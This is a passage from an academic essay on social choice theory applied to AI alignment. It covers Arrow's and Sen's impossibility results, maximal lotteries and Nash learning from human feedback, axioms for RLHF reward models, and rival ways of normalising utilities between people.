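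The cycle shows how a decisive set shrinks. Suppose Ana and Cleo are decisive together. Both rank brief above thorough, so the group does too. Only Cleo prefers cautious to thorough. If the group also ranks cautious above thorough, she has prevailed against everyone else. Otherwise, the group ranks thorough at least as high as cautious, so by transitivity it ranks brief above cautious. Only Ana prefers brief to cautious, so she has prevailed against everyone else. By independence, whoever prevailed would have done so on that pair however people ranked the third answer.

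We still have to extend the result from one pair to all of them. Suppose Ana prevailed on brief over cautious. Now suppose she ranks brief first, cautious second and thorough last, while Ben and Cleo both rank cautious first. The group ranks brief above cautious because Ana does, and cautious above thorough because everyone does, so it ranks brief above thorough. This argument doesn't depend on how Ben and Cleo rank brief against thorough, so Ana decides that pair too. Similar steps cover the other pairs.

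### Why cardinal utility alone does not help

Arrow's impossibility result still holds if the rule is given a cardinal utility function for each person instead of only a ranking, as long as utilities cannot be compared between people. Amartya Sen showed this in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He kept Arrow's conditions, with independence now meaning that the social ranking of x and y may depend only on people's utilities for x and y. He also required the social ranking to stay the same when each person's utilities undergo a separate positive affine change, since without comparability such changes lose no information.

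Separate affine changes can turn each person's two utilities into any other two in the same order, which is the straight-line argument that Blackorby and Bossert used. So the rule can use only that order, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

Cardinal utility lets us compare the gaps between one person's options, which a ranking alone doesn't. We can say, for instance, that Ana's drop from brief to thorough is three times her drop from thorough to cautious. Stating that fact takes three options, but independence lets a rule consult only two at a time. A rule that gives up independence can use the fact. For example, it can scale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, which measures every gap against the distance between that person's worst and best options. But when there are only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent gives one a 1 and the other a 0, so adding the numbers just counts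 votes.

Sen's result supports Arrow's stronger claim only if we accept both independence and Robbins's doubt about comparing people. If we reject the doubt, several rules become available. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers worked out many of them in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), as did Kevin Roberts in *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (1980). The table assumes unrestricted domain, Sen's version of independence and the Pareto condition. The last three rows also assume anonymity, meaning that swapping two people's entire lists of utilities makes no difference.

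| What the numbers carry | What the conditions permit | Who showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utility, no comparability | Only dictatorship | Arrow |
| Cardinal utility, no comparability | Only dictatorship | Sen |
| Ordinal utility, level comparability | Rules that follow whoever occupies a given position, such as the worst off (maximin) | Roberts |
| Cardinal utility, unit comparability | The sum of utilities | d'Aspremont and Gevers |
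| Cardinal utility, full comparability | Sums, maximin, and mixtures such as the average minus a penalty for inequality | Roberts |

Maximin can resemble dictatorship. If Cleo is the worst off whichever answer the assistant gives, maximin ranks the answers as she does, regardless of Ana's and Ben's rankings. She isn't a dictator, though, because someone else's ranking would decide if they were the worst off. Under stronger conditions, d'Aspremont and Gevers derived leximin, which breaks maximin's ties by looking at the next-worst-off person.

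### Arrow and Sen in RLHF

Mishra (2023) applied these theorems to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treating the people who judge outputs as voters. He concluded that no voting rule can satisfy Arrow's conditions while giving all judges equal weight, and he recommended that developers publish the rule they use. Otherwise, two companies with the same judges could train systems that behave differently, and outsiders would be unable to tell why.

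The recommendation is sensible, but one of his illustrations contains an error. He describes three groups of voters, with 30, 45 and 25 per cent of the votes, and names a winner under majority rule. The groups' rankings form a cycle, with majorities of 55, 75 and 70 per cent, so majority rule produces no winner.

Mishra also uses a different theorem of Sen's, the liberal paradox, which concerns individual rights and doesn't involve cardinal utility. In Sen's example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. Prude would most like nobody to read it, then to read it himself, then Lewd to read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, then nobody to read it. If each man may decide whether he himself reads the book, nobody reading beats Prude reading, because Prude prefers it, and Lewd reading beats nobody reading, because Lewd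 prefers it. But both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so no option respects both their rights and their unanimous preference.

Mishra infers that a model trained democratically through RLHF can't respect everyone's private preferences, and even that it will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it only rules out a procedure that succeeds for every possible combination of preferences. A procedure could still succeed for the combinations that actually occur. The conflict also arises only when everyone must share a single outcome. An assistant that answers Ana and Ben separately can often let each decide about their own answer, and Mishra himself recommends building systems for particular groups of users.

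### Choosing by lottery

Other researchers have built training methods that work directly with pairwise preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes two answers, y and y′, and predicts the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers y. They then look for a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each answer, that solves

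π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. We can think of this as a game in which each of two players picks a policy and scores the chance that people prefer their answer. The two scores always add up to 1, so neither player can guarantee more than one half. When both play π*, neither can gain by switching, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

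In the three-person cycle, each answer beats the next with probability 2/3. The table gives the scores of three policies.

| Policy | Against brief | Against thorough | Against cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Brief or thorough, half the time each | 5/12 | 7/12 | 1/2 |
| Each answer a third of the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last policy is the only solution. Any policy's three scores add up to 3/2 here, so if none is below one half, all three must equal one half, which happens only when the three answers are equally likely.

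Social choice theorists have known this solution since the 1960s and call it a maximal lottery. Wang, Liu and Jin point out the connection in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), as does *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). A maximal lottery is not subject to Arrow's theorem because it doesn't rank the options. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery gives that answer every time, and it randomises only when no such answer exists.

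By symmetry, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these cyclic preferences gives all three answers the same reward. Now let Ana, Ben and Cleo stand for groups with 36, 32 and 32 per cent of the population. When the data cover all pairs equally, fitted rewards follow each answer's average win rate, so brief gets a slightly higher reward than the others, and a system that simply maximises reward will always give the brief answer. If 4 per cent of the population moves from Ana's group to Ben's, the system will always give the thorough answer instead. The maximal lottery barely changes, with its probabilities for brief, thorough and cautious going from 36, 28 and 36 per cent to 36, 36 and 28 per cent. Munos and colleagues give a similar example and argue that the smoother response suits a diverse population better.

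Adding a near-copy of an answer can also change the outcome. Suppose developers add a second thorough answer, and everybody ranks it just below the first. The original thorough answer now wins more of its comparisons, and under the Borda count it leads with 6 points, to 5 for the brief answer and 4 for the cautious one. The maximal lottery still picks each of the three original answers a third of the time and never picks the copy. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by Florian Brandl and others that maximal lotteries are the only method with two properties. One is roughly this stability under near-copies. The other, population-consistency, requires that if two separate groups would each choose a certain lottery, the two groups combined would choose it too.

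To train a language model this way, Munos and colleagues have the current model write one answer and an opponent write another. The current model's reward is the preference model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer its answer. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the original one, which lets training converge to the equilibrium without storing earlier versions of a very large model. Like RLHF, the method penalises the model for straying from the original, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this penalty makes the equilibrium unique. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) seeks the same solution with a different procedure.

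Munos and colleagues report encouraging results from training models to summarise text, though a language model judged the summaries instead of people. The theoretical case also has a gap, because once the lottery has picked the brief answer, two thirds of the population would still have preferred the cautious one. A user who asks the same question twice may also get conflicting advice. Randomising is fair before the draw, and Peter Diamond raised the same issue of whether that is enough against Harsanyi.

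The method also uses weights. It adds up votes across people, counting each person once, whereas a utilitarian adds up utilities. The preference model returns a number for every pair of answers, so a score of one half could mean that people disagree, that they are indifferent, or that they found the two answers incommensurable and guessed.

### Do learned rewards respect rankings?

An ordinalist who keeps the reward model can at least check whether it agrees with people's rankings in clear cases. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) give two tests in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires the model to give answer x a higher reward than answer y if everyone prefers x. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to rank answers as the majority does if the majority's preferences form a transitive ranking that the model can express.

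Ge and colleagues describe each answer by numerical features x₁, x₂ and so on. They study linear rewards, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …, and assume that each person's ranking also comes from a linear reward. Training picks the θ's that minimise a loss, a penalty that grows the more the model favours an answer somebody rejected. They prove that Bradley–Terry training fails both tests, as does training with any other loss from a broad class of convex functions.

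*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how a model can contradict unanimous data, using a case with only one person. Suppose she gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first, so that her reward is 0.1x₁ + x₂. Three answers have features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). Her rewards for them are 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so she ranks a first, c second and b last.

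We can now fit a linear reward to her three pairwise choices, capping its size by requiring θ₁² + θ₂² = 1. Two of the choices compare a with b or c, which lie far from it along the first feature, so separating their rewards widely lowers the loss a lot. The choice between b and c hardly affects the loss because their features are almost the same. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, with θ close to (1, 0). That gives b a reward of about 0 and c a reward of about −0.01, which reverses her preference.

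With several people, disagreement does the work of the cap. When some prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, a large gap between the two rewards incurs a heavy penalty from one side, so the model can't simply scale all its rewards up. In the example that Ge and colleagues construct, a larger and a smaller group disagree about every pair of answers except one. Both prefer c′ to c, two answers with nearly identical features, and the fitted reward puts c on top. (A later paper, by Nasipuri and others, notes that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector but that the result stands once it is corrected.)

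The failure comes from restricting the form of the reward, not from using a scalar. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Bradley–Terry training respects unanimous preferences if the model can assign any reward to any answer. Developers can't avoid restricting the form, because a reward model has to score answers it has never seen. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with moderately richer forms, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. They conjecture that it can also fail for transformers of fixed size, the kind of network behind today's language models. These are existence proofs that use specially arranged answers, so we can't infer from them how often real reward models overrule unanimous preferences.

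Hollender and Kraiczy propose repairing the data instead. A comparison between two answers has a direction and a length in feature space, and in the one-person example the long comparisons outweighed the short one. They show that if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, provided at least two people's weights point in different directions. Covering all directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths differ. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions may require collecting new data.

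Majority consistency still fails in this idealised setting, although other researchers have summarised the work as showing that the repair has both properties. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here. If 51 per cent of people share one set of weights and 49 per cent share another, it forces the model to adopt the first set entirely, and a small shift in opinion then makes the model switch entirely to the second.

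The Pareto test seems most useful when there are few voters, because it applies only when they all agree. Thousands of judges will hardly ever be unanimous. But some developers have AI outputs judged against a short list of written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and each principle can be treated as a voter. A reward model would be plainly defective if it ranked one answer above another that was better on all three.

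Ge and colleagues instead change the rule. An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers it beats by a majority. Their rule puts in first place the highest-scoring answer that some linear reward could rank first without contradicting any unanimous preference, then fills each lower place in the same way. This rule passes both tests, but any linear reward that produces the right order satisfies it, so it does not determine the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which reinforcement learning needs.

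Sometimes no linear reward satisfies both conditions. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward must put the middle one between the others. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, therefore allow a correction, which they call slack, to each answer's linear reward and compute the smallest total slack that satisfies both conditions. For instance, if the linear rewards are 0, 1 and 2, adding 1.001 to the middle one ranks that answer first. The smallest total measures how far people's preferences are from any that a linear reward can express.

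Slack doesn't carry over to new answers, so Nasipuri and colleagues propose a second method that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset with separate labels for each judge, the resulting linear reward violated the two conditions 16.12 per cent less often than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model did. The gain is modest, and many violations remain.

No scalar reward, linear or not, can represent a cycle of preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses a cycle with the same 2/3 majorities as ours. For a Bradley–Terry model to predict a probability of 2/3, one reward must exceed the other by log 2, or about 0.69. The reward for brief must therefore exceed the reward for thorough by that amount, thorough must exceed cautious, and cautious must exceed brief. These three differences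 would add up to 3 log 2, but the differences around a cycle add up to zero for any real numbers.

A reward model's features may be too coarse to show the cycle. If they don't distinguish brief answers from cautious ones, the model has to give both the same reward. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest any predictor could achieve, is the sum of two parts. One comes from distinctions the features miss, and it shrinks as the features get richer. The other comes from preferences that no scalar can fit, and it tends to grow as richer features reveal more cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the total was often lowest for features of intermediate richness.

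This result is about prediction, so it does not show that the best-fitting level of detail is also the fairest. A coarse model fits well partly because it merges answers that people disagree about, and merging them does not resolve the disagreement.

### The objection from intensity

The most common complaint about rankings is that they ignore how much people care. Suppose Ana and Ben slightly prefer the brief answer to the thorough one, but Cleo takes a medicine with a dangerous interaction that only the thorough answer mentions. If these are the only two answers, majority rule and the maximal lottery both choose the brief one. No rule based on these rankings alone can treat Cleo differently from someone who merely enjoys long answers. Under suitable assumptions, one can calculate how much average welfare such rules may lose, and the loss can be large.

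An ordinalist in Robbins's tradition can agree that Cleo should get her warning. On this view, the judgment that her safety matters more than Ana's and Ben's convenience is a moral one, and developers should state it as a rule, for example that answers must mention dangerous interactions. People can then read and debate the rule. A weight inside a reward model is much harder to inspect, and the data that produced it couldn't have shown whose loss was greater.

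The rankings in Arrow's framework express people's values about whole social outcomes as well as their private tastes. If Ana knew what the brief answer might do to Cleo, she might well rank the thorough one first. So in some cases, rankings seem to miss intensity because the developer asked the judges which answer they liked without telling them who else would receive it.

Asking people to report the intensity of their preferences invites exaggeration, because a judge who wants her way has a reason to rate every preference ten out of ten. She can also misreport a ranking, but she at least can't put everything first.

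These replies work best when one interest is obviously more serious than the others. They are weaker when every available answer imposes a substantial loss on someone, because whoever writes the rules must then compare the losses to decide which to accept, and ordinalists hoped to avoid that comparison.

Rankings of packages can recover some of the missing information. Cleo might accept losing on tone, length and formatting in return for winning on warnings, and Ana might be glad to make that trade. If so, both rank the traded package above the one in which the majority wins every issue, and the Pareto condition supports the trade without comparing their utilities. This doesn't help someone who cares about only one issue and has nothing to offer in exchange. We could give everyone the same number of votes to spread over the issues as they like, but that treats a vote as worth the same to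 each person, which amounts to choosing a common unit.

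## The case for constructing a common unit

A planner can accept that people's choices supply no common unit and still add up their gains, by choosing a unit, announcing it and applying it to everyone. Supporters of this approach disagree mainly about which unit to choose, and a small example shows how much depends on the answer. Ana and Ben have the following utilities for four options:

| | a | b | c | d |
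|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These utilities come from preferences over lotteries, so we may multiply either row by any positive number. Choosing a common unit for Ana and Ben means choosing k, Ana's multiplier divided by Ben's. Nobody prefers c to b, and nobody prefers d to anything, so we only need to compare a and b. Option a scores k and option b scores 0.05k + 1, so a has the higher sum when k is above 1/0.95, or about 1.053.

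### Extended sympathy

Like Harsanyi's impartial observer, a planner can look for k by asking whether it is better to be Ana under one option or Ben under another. Kenneth Arrow called judgments of this kind extended sympathy. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate them with two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat, and Laurence prefers fish. Anyone can also rank the four lives of being Makena or Laurence, with that person's tastes, and eating meat or fish. This ranking contains level comparisons, and a ranking of lotteries over the four lives also contains unit comparisons.

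In our example, one gamble gives an even chance of being Ana under a or Ben under d, and another gives an even chance of being Ana under d or Ben under b. Someone who prefers the first gamble judges that Ana gains more by moving from d to a than Ben gains by moving from d to b, and therefore that k is above 1.

Other people may rank the same lives differently. Harsanyi relied on shared psychological laws to rule that out, but Broome replies that Harsanyi confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. If Ana had Ben's genes and upbringing, she would rank lives as he does, but it doesn't follow that she ranks them that way now.

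Greaves and Lederman think that preferences about being someone else make sense, since we understand the claim that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. But they argue that such preferences can't support a theory on which a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. If we combine everyone's rankings of lives, the result may overrule a person's own ranking of her possible lives, which contradicts the theory. We could instead call one life better than another only when all rational and informed people agree. But then a single such person who thinks education makes a life worse would make a life with more education incomparable to an otherwise identical life with less. Or we could require rational people to prefer whichever life is better. That guarantees agreement but makes the theory circular, because it was supposed to explain which life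 is better by what rational people prefer.

This is a serious problem for a theory of what well-being is, but less so for a planner who needs a value of k. She can use her own judgments about lives and publish them. Citizens can then see which judgments they disagree with, though they have no particular reason to defer to her.

### A range of weights

The planner may also doubt that her judgments are precise enough to fix a single value of k. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that economists had mostly treated welfare as either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. As a middle course, the planner can allow k to take any value within limits and rank one option above another only if its sum is higher for every permitted value. If she permits every positive k, she gets only the rankings that the Pareto principle supports, and if she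 permits just one, she gets a complete ranking.

Suppose she is confident that k is between 0.5 and 1.02. Option b then ranks above a, which the Pareto principle could not establish. Options a and c remain unranked, because a ranks above c only when k is above 1. If she extends the upper limit to 2, a and b become unranked too.

In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) applies a similar idea to well-being. He models comparisons as an incomplete ranking of "psychophysical states" and argues that this fits people's intuitions about comparing themselves with others and with their own past and future selves. For example, we can be sure that a person in agony is worse off than a person in comfort, even if we can't rank two moderately contented people.

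With partial comparability, the planner doesn't need a precise k, but she still has to defend the limits she sets on it. If she reports that k is at most 1.02, someone who believes it is 1.1 will want to know why.

### Normalising each person's utilities

Greaves and Lederman suggest that a defender of preference-based well-being might base interpersonal comparisons on the structure of each person's preferences. The best-known rule that does this is relative utilitarianism, also called range normalisation. It sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then adds up the utilities. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened Arrow conditions for preferences over lotteries. The main change is to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which no longer requires the group's ranking to ignore how strongly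 people prefer things. Ana's and Ben's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so k is 1 and range normalisation picks b, by 1.05 to 1.

Variance normalisation gives everyone's utilities the same standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends it as the method that most plausibly gives people an equal say. Half of Ben's utilities are at the top of his scale and half at the bottom, while three of Ana's are at or near the bottom of hers. On a shared 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviations are 0.5 for Ben and about 0.43 for Ana, so Ben's preferences account for more of the variation in the totals. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation corrects this, multiplying Ana's by about 2.35 and Ben's by 2. Option a now wins by about 2.35 to 2.12.

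Another rule makes each person's utilities add up to 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes this as the standard assumption in computational social choice, which studies voting and allocation with the tools of computer science. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a forum post, also describes a max–mean rule, which makes the distance between the average option and the best one the same for everyone. The table compares totals within each row without shifting the zeros.

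| What the rule equalises | k | Total for a | Total for b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best (range) | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | b |
| Standard deviation (variance) | 1.17 | 2.35 | 2.12 | a |
| Sum of utilities (unit-sum) | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.55 | a |
| Distance from average to best (max–mean) | 0.68 | 1.36 | 2.07 | b |

All four rules treat Ana and Ben symmetrically. Someone who asks only for equal treatment has therefore not yet said which option she wants.

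Normalisation already matters in work on AI systems. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant roughly 40 questions about what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list and greater equity. They estimated how much weight each participant puts on each goal. Multiplying all of one participant's weights by the same positive number doesn't change her choices, so they rescaled the weights to sum to 1, or made their squares sum to 1 where an algorithm required it.

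Both scalings describe one participant equally well, but they would give different results in a sum over participants. Someone who cares about only one of two goals has weights of 1 and 0 under both scalings. Someone who cares about both goals equally has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 if the weights sum to 1, but about 0.71 and 0.71 if their squares do, which would make her count for 41 per cent more. Zilberstein and colleagues report that current US policy achieves 66 per cent of the best possible result in hindsight and that their optimised policy achieves 95 per cent. Both figures are measured by the combined utility, so we can't use them to check whether it balances the participants correctly.

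### Dependence on the set of options

Critics object that these rules let options nobody would choose affect the outcome. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes, as Arrow had in 1951, that relative utilitarianism is sensitive to adding or removing dominated options. Suppose we add an option e that is no better than d for Ana and gives Ben −1. Ben's range is now twice as long as Ana's, so k rises to 2 and range normalisation switches from b to a, by 1.5 to 1.05. Variance normalisation can be even more fragile. If we delete c, which nobody prefers to b, the spreads change enough for b to win by about 2.23 to 2.17.

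Peitler and Schlag argue that the ranking of two options should depend to some extent on other options, using an example from Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and a cure saves the fifth. Four of the five children prefer x, and a rule that uses only preferences between x and y can't distinguish this from any other four-to-one vote. A rule can distinguish them if it also uses outcomes that are possible but not currently available, such as one of the other four dying. When those outcomes are included, the extra toy is a tiny part of each child's range of utility, and the cure is a large part of the fifth child's.

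Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of range normalisation, one that scales utilities over the available options and one that scales them over every option possible in the setting. I find the kindergarten case a strong reason to prefer the wider set, because scaling over x and y alone just counts votes, so the fifth child would die. The narrower set has some appeal in other cases. In an example Peitler and Schlag borrow from Sen, a polite guest declines the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two, so what is available can affect what is fair.

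Scaling over the wider set also answers the objection about dominated options, because adding or deleting an available option no longer changes anyone's scale. Dhillon and Mertens likewise assume a set broad enough to include each person's best and worst possible option. But the result depends heavily on which options count as possible. If Ben also longs for immortality, and it has utility 10 on his present scale, counting it as possible raises k to 10 and option a wins. Ordinary options then make little difference to Ben's normalised utility because he can imagine something far better. Peitler and Schlag limit the problem by requiring that adding options within everyone's existing range has no effect, but extreme hopes and fears fall outside that range.

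Arrow's practical reason for ignoring unavailable options was that nobody can observe people's preferences about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports Gerry Mackie's reply that Arrow's condition also excludes available third options, such as Ralph Nader when we compare Al Gore with George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election. Voters' opinions of Nader were as observable as any others. This reply supports a rule that scales utilities over the options on the ballot more than one that scales them over every conceivable option.

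People can also misreport their preferences. Normalisation prevents Ana from gaining influence by multiplying all her utilities by ten, but under range normalisation she can make options *a* and *b* tie by claiming that *b* is worth nothing to her. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, another forum post, notes that any normalisation that respects the Pareto principle and avoids dictatorship is vulnerable to lying and depends on irrelevant alternatives. Its author and three colleagues looked for a principled normalisation, but none stood out as clearly best.

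### Willingness to pay

Cost–benefit analysis usually measures a gain by what people would pay for it. Suppose Ana would pay up to $100 to get a rather than d, Ben would pay up to $100 to get b rather than d, and the amounts each would pay are proportional to their utilities. Option b then wins by $105 to $100. If Ana inherits money and would now pay up to $200, option a wins by $200 to $110, even though her preferences among the four options haven't changed.

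Some economists approve a policy whenever the winners could compensate the losers, which they say lets them avoid comparing people. Greaves and Lederman answer that this test still compares people, because it assumes that an extra dollar adds the same amount to anyone's well-being, however rich they are. An economist can respond by weighting poorer people's dollars more heavily, but she can't work out how large the weights should be from what people pay. Peitler and Schlag add that consumer surplus, the standard measure of what buyers gain in a market, can rank options differently when only their labels change.

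Money still has practical advantages. People are used to trading it against other goods, and its value doesn't depend on which four options a planner happens to list. Those advantages are greatest when people have similar incomes and the sums are small.

### The Nash product

The Nash product takes each person's gain over a fallback position and multiplies the gains together. If d is the fallback, option b scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and every other option scores zero, because each gives at least one person no gain, so the rule picks b. Doubling Ana's utilities doubles every product and preserves their order, so the rule doesn't need k. It does need an agreed fallback. If Ana could secure 0.1 without an agreement, option b would leave her worse off than her fallback.

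Allowing lotteries changes the answer. A lottery with about a 47 per cent chance of a and a 53 per cent chance of b gives Ana an expected utility of 0.5 and Ben about 0.53. The product is about 0.26, more than five times that of b alone. Peitler and Schlag object to the Nash solution because ranking a mixture above both of its parts violates the independence axiom. But anyone who agreed with Diamond about tossing a coin for the medicine may see this ranking as an advantage, because sharing the chances can raise the Nash product.

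### A virtual commodity

Caradonna and Raines argue that several of these methods, which look like separate proposals with separate justifications, differ only in their choice of unit. They start from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 complaint that there seems to be no "outside thing" two people can both measure to find out how their units of utility are related.

A common unit exists in a simple economy where everyone's utility equals the amount they have of one good plus a term that depends on a second good. Three more units of the first good raise anyone's utility by exactly 3, so that good serves as the unit. Caradonna and Raines generalise this to a "virtual commodity", a rule φ that specifies, for each state x and amount t, the state φₜ(x) that results from adding t units to x. Adding nothing must leave x unchanged, and adding t units and then s more must give the same state as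 adding t + s at once. The commodity may be entirely abstract. For example, adding it might scale up everything a household consumes by the same proportion.

A virtual commodity is a unit for a utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every amount t that can be added to it. A list of utility functions, one for each person, is interpersonally comparable if the same φ is a unit for all of them.

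Under this definition, whether a commodity can measure someone's utility depends only on her preferences, not on her feelings. Adding the same amount of the commodity to two states must never reverse her preference between them, and adding a positive amount must always make her better off. Caradonna and Raines prove that any commodity meeting both conditions is the unit of some utility function that represents her preferences. They also prove that every smooth utility function has such a unit, and that the unit fixes the function except for its zero.

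The definition excludes some lists of utilities. If two people have identical preferences, and we represent one person's by u and the other's by its cube, no commodity can be a unit for both. Under a mild technical condition, a list is comparable exactly when, at every state, some small change raises everyone's utility at the same rate. If Ana's and Ben's interests are completely opposed, no change benefits both, so no choice of utility functions makes their utilities comparable.

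Caradonna and Raines show that if a list passes the test, and if a strong Pareto principle, anonymity and independence in Sen's sense hold, a planner who uses only the comparisons the unit supports has to add the utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers had derived the same sum by assuming unit comparability, which the virtual commodity now provides.

### Three rules and their units

Caradonna and Raines apply the theory to lotteries over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes. If everyone likes a fixed shift of probability from some prizes to others, that shift is a commodity whose comparable utilities are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Adding these utilities produces a weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem, with weights that depend on which shift is the unit. Using a shift from the worst prize to the best gives relative utilitarianism.

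Ana and Ben don't share a best option, but we can use the same construction by moving some probability from d and dividing it equally between a and c. A shift of 0.1 raises each person's expected utility by 0.05, so treating this shift as the unit makes k equal to 1, as range normalisation does. If instead 46 per cent of the shifted probability goes to a and 54 per cent to c, Ana gains less than Ben from each unit, so her multiplier has to be larger and k is about 1.17, as in variance normalisation.

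The Nash product corresponds to a commodity that scales probabilities. Adding t units multiplies the chance of every prize except the worst, d, by eᵗ and takes the difference from the chance of d. If d has utility 0, this multiplies each person's expected utility by eᵗ, so its logarithm rises by t. The comparable utilities are therefore the logarithms of expected utilities, and ranking lotteries by their sum is the same as ranking them by the product of expected utilities. On this scale, going from a 10 to a 20 per cent chance of avoiding d counts as much as going from 20 to 40 per cent.

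Caradonna and Raines prove that, for a society with sufficiently varied preferences, the only common units for lotteries are shifts, scalings and combinations of the two. In such a society, lottery utilities can share a unit, and so can their logarithms, but their squares can't. This bears on the dispute between Harsanyi and his critics over whether lottery utility is the right scale. It narrows the choice considerably, but doesn't settle whether to use a sum or a Nash product, which can give different answers about whom to help.

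The theory also gives a reason not to use money as the common unit. Economists sometimes sum money-metric utilities, which record the income each household would need, at fixed reference prices, to live as well as it does now. Caradonna and Raines consider three households and two taxes that raise the same revenue. Two of the households spend 20 and 50 per cent of their income on the first good. The third is twice as rich as either of them and spends 80 per cent. If the unit is a proportional increase in consumption, taxing the first good causes a total loss of 0.65 and taxing the second causes a loss of 0.88, so the first tax is better. If we sum money metrics instead, the losses are about 1.55 and 1.31, so the second tax looks better. These money metrics have no common unit, even though they all use the same reference prices.

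This is a good reason to distrust the money-metric sum, but a weaker one to tax the first good. The proportional unit treats a 1 per cent change in consumption as equally important for rich and poor, an ethical judgment some people will reject.

### Is the choice of unit arbitrary?

Caradonna and Raines say explicitly that they are not measuring how people feel, or "the literal felicities experienced by each individual". Their test shows that a planner can consistently treat a list of utilities as sharing a unit, but not that one unit of the commodity does Ana as much good as it does Ben. Greaves and Lederman's objection to the dollar therefore also applies to any virtual commodity presented as a measure of well-being.

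There may also be many common units. In the four-option example, we can obtain any positive value of k by varying how we divide the probability taken from d between a and c. Every weighted sum with positive weights therefore corresponds to a common unit. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that when several units exist, a planner needs further economic or ethical reasons to choose among them.

A supporter can reply that other measurements also involve conventions, and that a stated unit is easier to criticise than an unstated one. I think the second point is right, but the comparison with other measurements is weaker than it looks. Switching from miles to kilometres never changes which of two roads is longer, whereas switching from one admissible unit of utility to another can change whether a or b wins. A planner with no reason to favour any of these units can follow Sen and accept only the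 rankings that hold under all of them, which leaves a and b unranked in this example.

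## The case that some values do not fit one scale

A planner who can't determine how Ana's utility compares with Ben's may have to leave two policies unranked. A person deciding only for herself can also be unable to rank her options when they serve different values. A common unit of utility between people wouldn't help her, because she isn't comparing people.

### No common unit, no ranking, or parity

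The claim that values don't fit one scale may mean that they have no common unit, that some options can't be ranked, or that some options are "on a par". In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang separates these claims. She calls two values incommensurable if no single unit measures both. She finds it hard to believe that apple pie with whipped cream is exactly 1.43 units more pleasurable than apple pie without. But we can rank things without a unit. A lifetime achievement adds more to a life than a slice of pie does, even if nobody can say how many times more.

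Chang calls two options incomparable if no ranking relation holds between them. Options on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She regards parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

Authors use "incommensurable" differently. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses it for any pair of options that violates completeness, which covers both incomparability and parity. We follow Wang's usage.

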